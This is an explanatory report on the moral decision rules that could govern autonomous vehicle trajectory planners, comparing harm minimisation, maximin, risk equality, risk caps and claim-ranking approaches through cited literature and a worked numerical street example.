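# Choosing among moral decision rules for autonomous vehicles under uncertainty

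## What has to be decided, and where the decision sits in the software

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck whose software does the driving. At the top two levels of automation defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers, 4 and 5, the vehicle handles every driving task without human help. Such vehicles are already in service. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's driverless fleet had by then covered well over 100 million miles.

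Driving at any real speed carries some risk, even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails. Goodall (2014) concludes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that a vehicle with no human driver must therefore continuously decide how much risk to accept and how to divide it among the people nearby. A moral decision rule is the principle by which the vehicle ranks its possible manoeuvres when people's interests conflict. Philosophers and engineers have proposed rules that minimise total harm, share risk fairly, follow duties and traffic law, copy people's preferences, protect the occupant, or hedge across moral theories. Choosing among them is hard partly because nobody knows exactly what will happen on the road, and partly because people would disagree about what is right even if they did know.

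### From sensors to steering

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides the driving software into perception, decision-making and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, which might include a cyclist twenty metres ahead, a parked van and a wet road. Decision-making works at three scales. Mission planning picks the route, behavioural planning picks a local aim such as overtaking, and motion planning works out the steps to achieve it. Control converts these steps into steering angles and speeds.

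Prediction comes between perception and planning, and it introduces a large share of the uncertainty. The cyclist may hold a steady line, wobble, or turn left without a signal, so a single forecast path would be misleading. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) use a neural network that outputs a most likely path with a two-dimensional bell curve around it. They calculate the probability of collision from the overlap between that curve and the car's intended position, allowing for the shapes of both the car and the other road user.

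The planner is the software that acts on these forecasts. In a common design, it generates candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at every point on it. A formula called a cost function scores each candidate, and the planner picks the one with the lowest score. The car follows that trajectory for a fraction of a second, and then the planner starts again with fresh data. Moral choices therefore usually appear as small, routine adjustments, such as giving a cyclist thirty centimetres more room or changing lanes slightly later, made thousands of times an hour.

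Some companies have stopped keeping these stages apart. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older modular code for an "end-to-end" network, trained as a whole from sensor input to driving output. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo also trains end to end, but its network keeps recognisable parts. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories.

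In a hand-built planner, an auditor can find the number that sets how much a pedestrian's risk counts, but a fully learned planner may not contain such a number, even though its behaviour still implies one.

### Harm and risk

Harm is the estimated injury to a person in a collision, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst). Somebody has to build that scale. Geisslinger and colleagues start from physics, with the change in speed that a crash forces on road user A when it collides with B:

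$$\Delta v_A = V \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here m is mass and V is the relative speed of the two, worked out from how fast each is moving and the angle at which they meet. The fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it. Take a 1,500 kg car and a motorcycle that weighs 250 kg with its rider. The motorcycle absorbs about 86 per cent of the relative speed and the car about 14 per cent. A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

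$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people protected by a vehicle body and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no such protection. They tied the harm scale to the probability of serious injury, so a harm of 0.5 means roughly a 50% chance of serious injury.

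Even this statistical model involves moral decisions. It leaves out age, gender and property damage, and it does not rank death against a lifelong disabling injury.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. The definition comes from older fields of safety engineering. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is an expected loss of one life.

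The same paper reproduces a table from a Google patent in which a car waits behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The software evaluates moving one lane to the left to see better. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the information from the camera's current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, so it counts equally against the move. The patent's numbers are only illustrations, but any working system of this type needs numbers in the same places, including a magnitude for hitting a pedestrian, which no sensor can supply.

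Multiplying probability by harm also hides the difference between an unlikely severe harm and a likely minor one. A 1 per cent chance of a harm of 0.9 and a 90 per cent chance of a harm of 0.01 give the same risk, though few people would consider them equivalent. Some decision rules accept this result, while others are designed largely to avoid it.

### Where a moral rule can enter

The crudest method is a hard constraint, such as "Never drive onto the pavement", which removes a manoeuvre from the options however good its score. Constraints are easy to state and check, and they work until every available manoeuvre breaks one of them. If the software then recommends nothing, the vehicle may simply stop, which Goodall notes is often unsafe on a fast road. Engineers therefore usually allow a manoeuvre that breaks a constraint when nothing else is left, but give it a very large penalty, which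 makes the constraint closer to a cost term.

A priority order handles the same problem by ranking the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule in the "rulebook" measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed-limit rule, for instance, can count the seconds spent above 45 km/h. In a fully ranked rulebook, a lower rule matters only when options tie on all the higher ones. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, the car cannot stop in time, and the only clear path crosses a double solid line. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", the car crosses. Because no option is strictly forbidden, the planner can always pick the least bad one.

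Weights, unlike a priority order, allow trade-offs between considerations. A weight is the number that sets how much one consideration counts in the cost function, and a simple cost function adds up weighted terms for risk, travel time and comfort. A large enough time saving can therefore always outweigh a given increase in risk to a pedestrian, which a priority order that ranks safety above travel time would never allow. Designers can imitate a strict ranking by setting a weight very high, but *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter on turning ethical principles into vehicle control, cautions that this works only to an extent.

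*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation that the make-up of the risk term can change what a car does. The risk in an encounter can differ depending on whose perspective is taken. A cyclist stands to lose more in a crash than the people in the car, and a driver who has the car in a blind spot cannot predict what it will do. The paper's planner can be set to use the risk from the car's own perspective, the risk from everyone else's, or the average of the two. At a simulated T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when the planner used the car's own perspective. On either of the other settings, with the rest of the planner unchanged, it stopped and let the vehicle pass. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that balancing such interests currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer.

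In learned systems the moral rule is less visible because it is part of the training signal. Reinforcement learning trains a driving model by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good behaviour and penalties for bad. At Waymo a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving and flags what needs improvement. The company trains its driving models to be safe, comfortable and compliant. These aims can conflict, and when they do, the training signal has to favour one over another. Designers can also use a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour people would prefer. Its moral content depends on who supplied the judgments and which questions they answered.

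How a car will treat people in a crash also depends on what seem like engineering decisions about sampling its training data. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers on a team who disagree about how much of the data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants half of it to show them, while the other wants none, arguing that such accidents are rare and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even cause more accidents.

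A single vehicle can use several of these at once, with a learned model proposing trajectories and a separate check rejecting some of them. In every case people chose the combination, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that it makes good sense to question the engineers who picked the car's objectives, but that it would be absurd to place a moral obligation on the car itself.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

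Factual uncertainty means not knowing what is there or what will happen. Goodall describes a car that must decide whether to change lanes. Its software gives 90 per cent confidence that it has detected a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and 98 per cent certainty that the blind spot is clear. Better sensors and prediction would make all three estimates more accurate.

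Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory or rule is right, and better sensors do not reduce it. A car that predicted every trajectory perfectly would still need a principle for dividing the danger between a pedestrian and its own passenger.

The standard theory of decision-making under risk keeps the two apart, and Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, applies it to driving. List the ways the world might turn out, ω₁ to ωₙ. A credence, written cr, is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and each possible world gets one. Each action a leads to some outcome xᵢ in world ωᵢ, and a utility function u assigns that outcome a moral value. The best-known rule then picks the action with the highest credence-weighted total:

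$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Suppose the car is approaching a crossing. In one world the pedestrian steps out, and in the other she stays on the kerb. Gentle braking is dreadful if she steps out and pleasant if she stays, while hard braking is mildly annoying either way. Factual uncertainty enters through cr, which sets how likely each world is. Moral uncertainty enters through u, which sets how much worse a dreadful outcome is than a mildly annoying one, and whether it matters that the pedestrian had right of way.

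Engineers divide the work in much the same way. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) proposed a simple objective that multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and sums the results. Goodall calls the outcomes and their probabilities the most technically complex part, and severity the most morally difficult.

The line between empirical and moral uncertainty is not always sharp. How cautious to be when a probability estimate is unreliable is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because any answer makes some people safer and others less safe. Moral uncertainty also applies to the whole formula, not just to u, because under some rules a weighted sum is the wrong way to compare actions. A person can also have credences in moral theories, such as 0.6 in one and 0.4 in another, which is where the idea of hedging comes from.

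### From the trolley problem to risk management

Public discussion of these decisions began with the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people accept the diversion, but most also refuse to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though one person would die to save five in both cases. For many philosophers, the real problem is to explain that difference. Around 2015 the press replaced the trolley with a driverless car, and the Moral Machine website then collected answers to such dilemmas from people around the world.

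Engineers had reasons to be impatient with the trolley problem, and Goodall lists the usual ones: it offers only two options, fixes their outcomes in advance, assumes perfect knowledge, and almost never happens. Critics who reject the trolley problem can then dismiss vehicle ethics altogether, which Goodall thinks would be a serious mistake.

The paper proposes risk management instead, and its best example involves no crash. Another patent describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. The effect on any one trip is negligible, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been consulted.

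Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, made the philosophical case against the analogy with the trolley problem. The person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas many parties decide in advance how cars will behave and can take any consideration into account. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which nobody can ignore for a product on public roads.

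Their third objection is that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain. They describe a truck that veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers, where the only escape is a swerve that would hit an elderly man on the pavement. In practice, the car's software can only estimate the truck's weight and speed. The truck driver may brake at the last moment, and the man may step aside. Many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill him might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save five. Nearly all the judgments driving software has to make involve weighing risks like this.

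Keeling concedes a good deal of this but still defends the thought experiments. A simplified case can isolate one morally relevant property, just as the ideal gas law helps explain real gases although none of them is ideal. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, and the crowd will die, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving everyone else. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling expects most people to think braking is permissible, in which case something else matters too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

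Trolley cases help to settle u in the formula, but they don't help with cr. Keeling agrees that they don't work as direct instructions for a car, because a car will seldom have the information that such instructions require.

Suppose a trolley case convinces a design team that it should save as many lives as possible. Basl and Behrends argue that the way to do that may be to train the car to avoid dangerous situations and to ignore unavoidable crashes altogether. The finished car might then, in some very rare case, hit five people where it could have hit one, even though the team had followed its principle correctly.

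*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) is milder than the 2016 paper. It argues that comparing real crashes with the trolley problem is bound to be useful at least indirectly, because listing the differences makes clear what matters in real crashes. By then the two sides of the dispute were fairly close. Trolley cases can test which values belong in a decision rule, but applying the rule on a road requires probabilities.

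### An example with numbers

This report uses one situation to compare the rules. A car with one occupant is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out against the signal. A motorcyclist is riding lawfully in the next lane to the left, and there is a barrier to the right. The planner can choose to brake in a straight line, swerve left towards the motorcyclist's lane, or swerve right into the barrier.

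The numbers below are invented. Each cell is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Motorcyclist | Occupant | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0 | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.156 |
| Swerve left | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Swerve right | 0 | 0 | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120 | 0.120 |

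The harm to the occupant changes from row to row because hitting a pedestrian barely jolts the people in a car, while hitting a barrier can injure them.

Real streets may offer fewer such choices. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) argues, based on tyre grip and the limits of what a car can know, that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to such a dilemma. The example assumes that both swerves are physically possible and that the estimates are right. Even under these assumptions, the decision rules will give different answers for this table.

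## Minimising total expected harm

The rule that is simplest to write down tells the planner to work out each person's risk, add the risks together and pick the manoeuvre with the smallest total:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(a)\,H_i(a)$$

Here a is a manoeuvre, N is the number of people nearby, and pᵢ and Hᵢ are the collision probability and the harm for person i.

In the street example, the car swerves left because that option has the lowest total expected harm, 0.100. This lowers the risk to the pedestrian and raises it for the motorcyclist. The formula doesn't account for the fact that the pedestrian had stepped out against the signal while the motorcyclist was riding lawfully.

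A trajectory lasts several seconds and a collision could happen at any point on it, so a working planner must combine the risks at different moments into one value for each person. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value of probability times harm along the trajectory, because the risks at successive moments are not independent. They then add these values together, divide the total by the number of road users, and call the result the Bayes principle. The division keeps the risk term from growing on a crowded street and outweighing the other terms in the cost function, without changing which manoeuvre has the lowest total risk in a given scene.

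### Why selfish people might agree to it

The rule's main attraction is its impartiality. A unit of risk counts the same whether it falls on the car's owner, a cyclist or a stranger on the pavement, so nobody can complain that the rule gives their injuries less weight than other people's.

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller offered a further reason to accept this rule, one meant for people who care mostly about themselves. Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct the argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* before criticising it. In their reconstruction, every owner can choose between a car that protects its occupants above all and a car that minimises total harm. Each owner does better with the protective car, whatever the others choose, but if everyone picks it, everyone is worse off than if they had all picked the harm-minimising car. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and self-interested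 people would want a common rule to get them out of it.

Gogoll and Müller then ask which common rule such people would want. Nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, so each person should assume an equal chance of occupying any of them. Writing Rᵢ for person i's risk, the risk that each of them expects to bear is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

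which is just the average risk, the same quantity as the Bayes principle. In the street example, someone with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the motorcyclist or the occupant faces 0.052 if the car brakes, 0.040 if it swerves right and 0.033 if it swerves left. A purely selfish person would choose left.

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning in 1953 to argue that a just society would maximise average utility. He made ignorance a moral condition, requiring people to choose as if they did not know their own place in society. Gogoll and Müller treat ignorance as a fact about traffic. Their version is easier to attack because that ignorance is only partial. Someone who walks everywhere can be fairly sure of not being the occupant, and so has a selfish reason to want a rule that favours pedestrians. The argument works for people who walk, ride and drive in roughly equal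 measure, but everyone else has to set aside what they know about themselves, as Harsanyi required.

Simulations give the rule some practical support. The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues built comes close to applying it when it averages the car's perspective with everyone else's. In 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway, this setting cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent, compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective. Pure altruism did worst overall, putting the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the averaged setting did. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not react to the car, so the figures might differ among real drivers.

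### Estimating injuries before the crash

A planner has a fraction of a second to estimate H, and the people at risk may face quite different kinds of injury. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) works through one such case. A car that cannot stop in time must either hit a rigid barrier straight ahead, which injures its occupants, or steer into the next lane, where there may be pedestrians. It brakes either way, but starting at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) with ten metres to go, it still hits at 17.3 metres per second.

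For pedestrians, Pickering and Burnham took impact speed as the measure of severity, drawing on crash records. For occupants, they used the distance by which the front of the car crumples. They had a detailed crash simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, but an emergency calls for something much quicker, so they replaced it with a weight on a spring. The peak crumple δ then depends only on the impact speed v, the car's mass m and the spring's stiffness k:

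$$\delta = v\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

The car crumples by 0.69 metres when it carries two people and crashes at 17.3 metres per second, and wreckage starts to push into the cabin beyond 0.59 metres. Pickering and Burnham tuned the spring using a test crash, in which its peak crumple was within 4 per cent of the detailed simulation's.

Crumple distance and impact speed can't be compared directly, so the method maps both onto a five-level scale whose middle level is where injuries start to become potentially fatal. Each person at level n has a harm score of (n!)², which gives 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. This steep rise is meant to steer the car away from severe crashes. The software interpolates between levels, multiplies the score by the number of people on each path and chooses the path with the lower total.

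They compared this rule with one that never changes course, labelled deontological, in 45 cases combining three speeds, zero to two occupants, and zero to four pedestrians. With nobody in the car, both rules always sent it into the barrier, with a harm score of zero. With one occupant, the harm scores over 15 cases totalled 1,096 for the harm-minimising rule and 1,406 for the deontological rule. With two occupants, the totals were 1,531 and 2,150.

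The harm-minimising rule always takes the path with less expected harm, so it cannot end up with the higher total if the same scale is used to score the results. On the published figures, about 91 per cent of the reduction in harm with one occupant, and about 70 per cent with two, came from cases where the other lane was empty and any sensible driver would have moved over. The rest came from hitting pedestrians to spare the people in the car. Under this rule, the car steered into a lone pedestrian at 16 and 20 metres per second with one occupant, and at all three speeds with two. With two occupants at 16 metres per second, it also steered into a pair of pedestrians.

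One of the published costs also appears to be wrong by the paper's own formula. For two occupants at 20 metres per second, the crumple lies about 71 per cent of the way from level 3 to level 4, so the cost of hitting the barrier should be 2 × (0.2946 × 36 + 0.7054 × 576), or about 834. The paper gives 390, which is the result if the two weights are swapped. The cost is 476 for hitting two pedestrians and 715 for hitting three, so the car would hit the barrier at 390 but steer into either group at 834. An error like this in a real car would be very hard to notice from outside.

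More recent methods estimate probability and severity in a single calculation. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) does this for a vehicle encountering another whose position, heading and speed are uncertain. It estimates severity from the energy of the impact and how the vehicles collide, and it runs fast enough for a planner to use on the road. It does not determine how to weigh an injury to one person against a different injury to another.

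### The person who was not in the way

The pedestrians hit by the car in Pickering and Burnham's cases would have been unhurt if it had stayed on course, and so would the motorcyclist in the street example. Hübner and White think this matters more than total harm. They liken the contractarian argument to the argument for the "survival lottery", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. In this scenario, transplant surgery is perfect and everyone holds a number. Whenever two or more patients will die without new organs, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill its holder to save them. The lottery reduces the total number of deaths and gives each person a better chance of survival. The selfish reasoning that supports the harm-minimising car therefore also supports the lottery, which very few people are willing to accept.

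Hübner and White would still have a car minimise total harm among the people already involved in a crash, but would forbid it to involve anyone else, even to reduce the number of deaths. Gogoll and Müller left open who counts as affected. Hübner and White reply that a contractarian has no principled way to exclude bystanders, since anyone might turn out to be one.

They offer two accounts of who is uninvolved. The first draws on Philippa Foot, who holds that a person's negative right not to be harmed outranks another person's positive right to be saved. On this account, the uninvolved are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. The second draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that the strength of people's claims against harm depends on their circumstances. Someone sitting in a roadside café never chose to enter traffic, gains nothing from the car and can fairly expect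 to be safe, and so has a stronger claim than anyone on the road.

These accounts differ on the motorcyclist. Foot's would rule out a swerve into an occupied lane, leaving the barrier as the option with the lowest total expected harm (0.120). Taken strictly, it might also protect the occupant, since braking would leave the occupant almost unhurt. On Thomson's account, the motorcyclist has accepted the ordinary hazards of traffic, and the car may still swerve left. Hübner and White do not choose between the two, which leaves a large question open for whoever writes the software.

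Defenders of minimising total expected harm can also cite Foot, who thought that the driver of a runaway trolley, unlike a surgeon, will harm somebody whichever way the trolley goes, and so should harm as few people as possible. A car about to run someone down seems closer to the trolley case than to the surgeon's. The lottery also kills its victim for certain, whereas the swerve gives the motorcyclist a 10 per cent chance of a collision. Every car that passes a café puts the customers at a minute risk, so an absolute ban on endangering uninvolved people would end driving. The ban therefore needs a risk threshold, and setting one means weighing risks again.

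The objection still seems right about pavements. People can walk beside traffic without fear only if they can count on cars to stay off the pavement, even when driving onto it would reduce total expected harm. A selfish contractarian could want that assurance too.

### Helmets and seat belts

A rule that compares injuries will tend to send the car towards whoever is better protected. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives the standard example in a chapter of the collection *Autonomes Fahren*. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the collision would cause a harm of 0.9 to the rider without a helmet and 0.5 to the rider with one. If everything else is equal, a car that minimises total harm will hit the rider with the helmet. Lin objects that this penalises people for being responsible and might encourage some riders to leave their helmets off.

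Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, do the same with seat belts. A car that cannot stop will hit a vehicle whose passenger is not wearing a seat belt, unless it swerves into another vehicle whose passenger is wearing one. To maximise lives saved, it should swerve. Furey and Hill find that immoral, partly because it matters whether a rule discourages recklessness. The Ethics Centre adds a driver who plays "chicken" by driving on the wrong side of the road, straight at an autonomous car. It asks whether the autonomous car's passengers should bear extra risk to avoid a crash that only the other driver's lawbreaking would cause.

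Designers can keep such information out of the harm estimate. The harm model that Geisslinger and colleagues use has no input for helmets, so wearing one does not change the estimate. But the car will then sometimes cause the worse of two injuries when it could have known which was worse. Designers also cannot leave out protection altogether, because the comparison that steers the car towards a helmeted cyclist also makes it prefer hitting another car to hitting a cyclist, and most people would want it to do that.

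Someone committed to minimising harm can also reply that the objection applies the rule too narrowly. If targeting helmets led people to stop wearing them, total harm would rise, so the rule itself would require designers to ignore helmets. This reasoning is sound, but forced choices between two riders must be so rare that it is hard to imagine anyone giving up a helmet because of them. The complaint about incentives is therefore the weaker half of the objection. The unfairness to the careful rider remains even if nobody's behaviour changes, and a sum of injuries cannot represent it. The Ethics Centre suggests adjusting the sum for legality, and some planners that aim to spread risk fairly apply a responsibility discount to people who created the danger.

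### One scale for every injury

Adding harms together assumes that they are amounts of the same thing. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes a critic, Liu, who says such calculations treat people as "seemingly featureless and identical" units and focus on the quantity of harm instead of its character. In the essay's example of a choice between a child and a grandmother, counting the years of life each has left would favour the child and might build ageism into the car.

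Even if age is left out, someone has to decide how much weight to give each level of injury. On Pickering and Burnham's scale, one person at level 4 outweighs fifteen people at level 3. If the weights rose evenly from 1 to 5 instead, two people at level 3 would outweigh one at level 4. Pickering and Burnham give a reason for wanting a steep scale, but no evidence for those ratios.

Minimising total expected harm can endanger one person's life to spare many people trivial injuries. Suppose thirty bus passengers each have a 40 per cent chance of a bruise, which counts as a harm of 0.01. Their expected harms add up to 0.12. A cyclist with a one-in-eight chance of a harm of 0.9 has an expected harm of about 0.11, so the rule would endanger the cyclist's life to prevent the bruises.

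A defender of the rule can argue that the problem is the weight given to a bruise, not the adding up of harms. If a bruise counts for 0.001, the passengers' total drops to 0.012 and the rule protects the cyclist. It would then take nearly three hundred passengers to reverse the decision, and a car will seldom face that choice. Any car that chooses between different injuries also has to weigh them somehow, and weights that designers have written down can at least be challenged. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the car could avoid comparing injuries. It does not answer those who believe that no number of bruises should outweigh a life, because under a simple sum enough bruises always will.

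A more modest defence treats minimising expected harm as only one condition of right action. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, treat maximising utility as one of three principles that an action must satisfy to be right, alongside generalisation (roughly, whether everyone could act on the same reasons) and respect for autonomy. On that view, a manoeuvre could have the lowest total expected harm of the available options and still be wrong because it violates one of the other two principles.

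## Sharing risk fairly

The sum of everyone's risks doesn't show who bears them. Philosophers and engineers who think distribution matters as well as the total have proposed several rules for cars. A car could protect whoever stands to lose most, keep everyone's risk roughly equal, refuse to expose anyone to more than a fixed limit, or rank people's claims and act on the strongest. Engineers in Munich have built most of these ideas into one planner and published the code, so anyone can examine how they interact.

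The rules already give different answers in the street example, where the car can brake towards the pedestrian, swerve left towards the motorcyclist or swerve right into the barrier.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk | Average gap between two people's risks | Highest individual risk | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.5 |
| Swerve left | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.8 |
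| Swerve right | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.2 |

The last column ignores probability and records only the most serious injury that could result.

### Protecting the worst-off

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The political philosopher John Rawls made it famous in 1971, when he argued that people would choose it for their society if they had to agree on terms behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. They would guard against the worst position because they would not assume any probabilities. Harsanyi also has people choose without knowing their position, but they choose the highest average because they assume an equal chance of being anyone. The veil alone doesn't establish which way of reasoning is right.

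The philosopher Derek Leben turned maximin into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The software estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If every figure ties, it chooses between them at random.

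The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes, it still hits them, and each has a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, its one passenger has a 0.01 chance. In either case, the people not involved in the collision have a 0.99 chance. The algorithm compares the lowest survival chance under each option, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, and picks the option with the higher one, so the car brakes. Braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths, against 1.0 for swerving. If the two low survival figures were swapped, the car would swerve.

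Leben replies that people who did not know which of the five they would be might accept this. But they would do so only if they ignored the fact that four of the five positions are in front of the car. Leben also points out that every rule, followed consistently, produces some results that look wrong. But here several lives depend on a difference of 0.04 between two survival estimates, and it is hard to believe that any car could estimate survival so precisely.

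Keeling rejects Leben's proposal in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). One weak point in the analogy with Rawls is what the people behind the veil are dividing. Rawls had them divide "primary goods", things that anyone would want whatever else they wanted. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but it is less obvious that a probability of survival is.

The choice maximin recommends also depends on the quantity it is applied to. Leben's survival probabilities already allow for the chance that no collision happens, so the closest match in the table is the highest individual risk. The car then swerves left, where nobody faces a risk above 0.080. Geisslinger and colleagues apply maximin to harm alone, which sends the car right, because an injury of 0.2 to the occupant is the mildest of the three worst cases. They left probability out deliberately because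 their other terms all use risk, which cannot distinguish a likely bruise from an unlikely death, and they wanted one term that could.

The drawback is that the motorcyclist's possible injury of 0.8 would count just as heavily against the left swerve if its probability were one in a million instead of one in ten. The planner's forecasts are bell curves, which never reach zero, so almost any path carries some chance of a severe collision. Used alone, a rule like this mostly makes a car drive slowly.

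### Equal risk and capped risk

An equality rule tries to keep people's risks close together. The Munich planner measures inequality by taking the difference between each pair of risks and averaging:

$$J_E = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Here Rᵢ is person i's risk and N is the number of people, so the denominator is the number of pairs. In the street example, the left swerve has the lowest score, 0.047.

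A car can also equalise risk by endangering everyone. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection, and Geisslinger (2024) illustrates it with two options in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. In the first, two people are both certain to suffer the greatest possible harm. In the second, one person has a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1 and the other is safe. A car following the equality rule would choose the first option, because both people face the same risk.

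Nobody proposes using equality alone. Combined with total risk, it discourages the planner from putting one person in great danger for a small reduction in total risk. It also tends to favour pedestrians and cyclists. The harm model predicts worse injuries for them than for people inside vehicles, so they often start with the highest risk, and evening out the risks then means lowering theirs.

A cap on risk protects each person without comparing them with anyone else. Suppose the limit in the street example is 0.1 per person. Braking exposes the pedestrian to 0.150 and the barrier exposes the occupant to 0.120, so only the left swerve is permissible, however the designers weigh everything else. If the limit is 0.05, no manoeuvre satisfies it and the car needs another rule, a difficulty that any hard constraint faces.

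Caps are more useful in ordinary driving, where a car can usually avoid creating the risk. Geisslinger simulated a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, the planner's incentive to regain its target speed grew as the car slowed, until it overtook. With a cap of 10⁻⁷, it stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking or safe distances. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger before it began overtaking.

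Somebody still has to choose the limit. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt by comparing autonomous vehicles with other kinds of transport and allowing for what people are psychologically willing to accept. Limiting the risk of each plan also does not limit the total risk over many plans. A passenger exposed to a risk of exactly 10⁻⁷ in every two-second stretch would accumulate a risk of about 0.00018 in an hour, or roughly one serious injury in 5,600 hours of driving. The 10⁻⁷ was only an illustration, but it shows how strict a limit has to be to guarantee much.

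### Ranking people's claims

The bus passengers' bruises in the previous section can outweigh a cyclist's life because a sum adds small injuries together. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by comparing individuals' claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Under its Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the road has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim is stronger the worse that person's injury would be. Evans and colleagues take the restriction on adding claims from contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, in which objections to a principle must come from individuals and cannot be combined.

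Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to put that person first. In one illustrative ranking, young pedestrians come top, followed by old pedestrians, then young and old vehicle passengers, with adult pedestrians and adult passengers last. Evans and colleagues do not insist on these categories, and they acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects distinctions by age or gender. Without those distinctions, there may be little left to rank except the type of road user.

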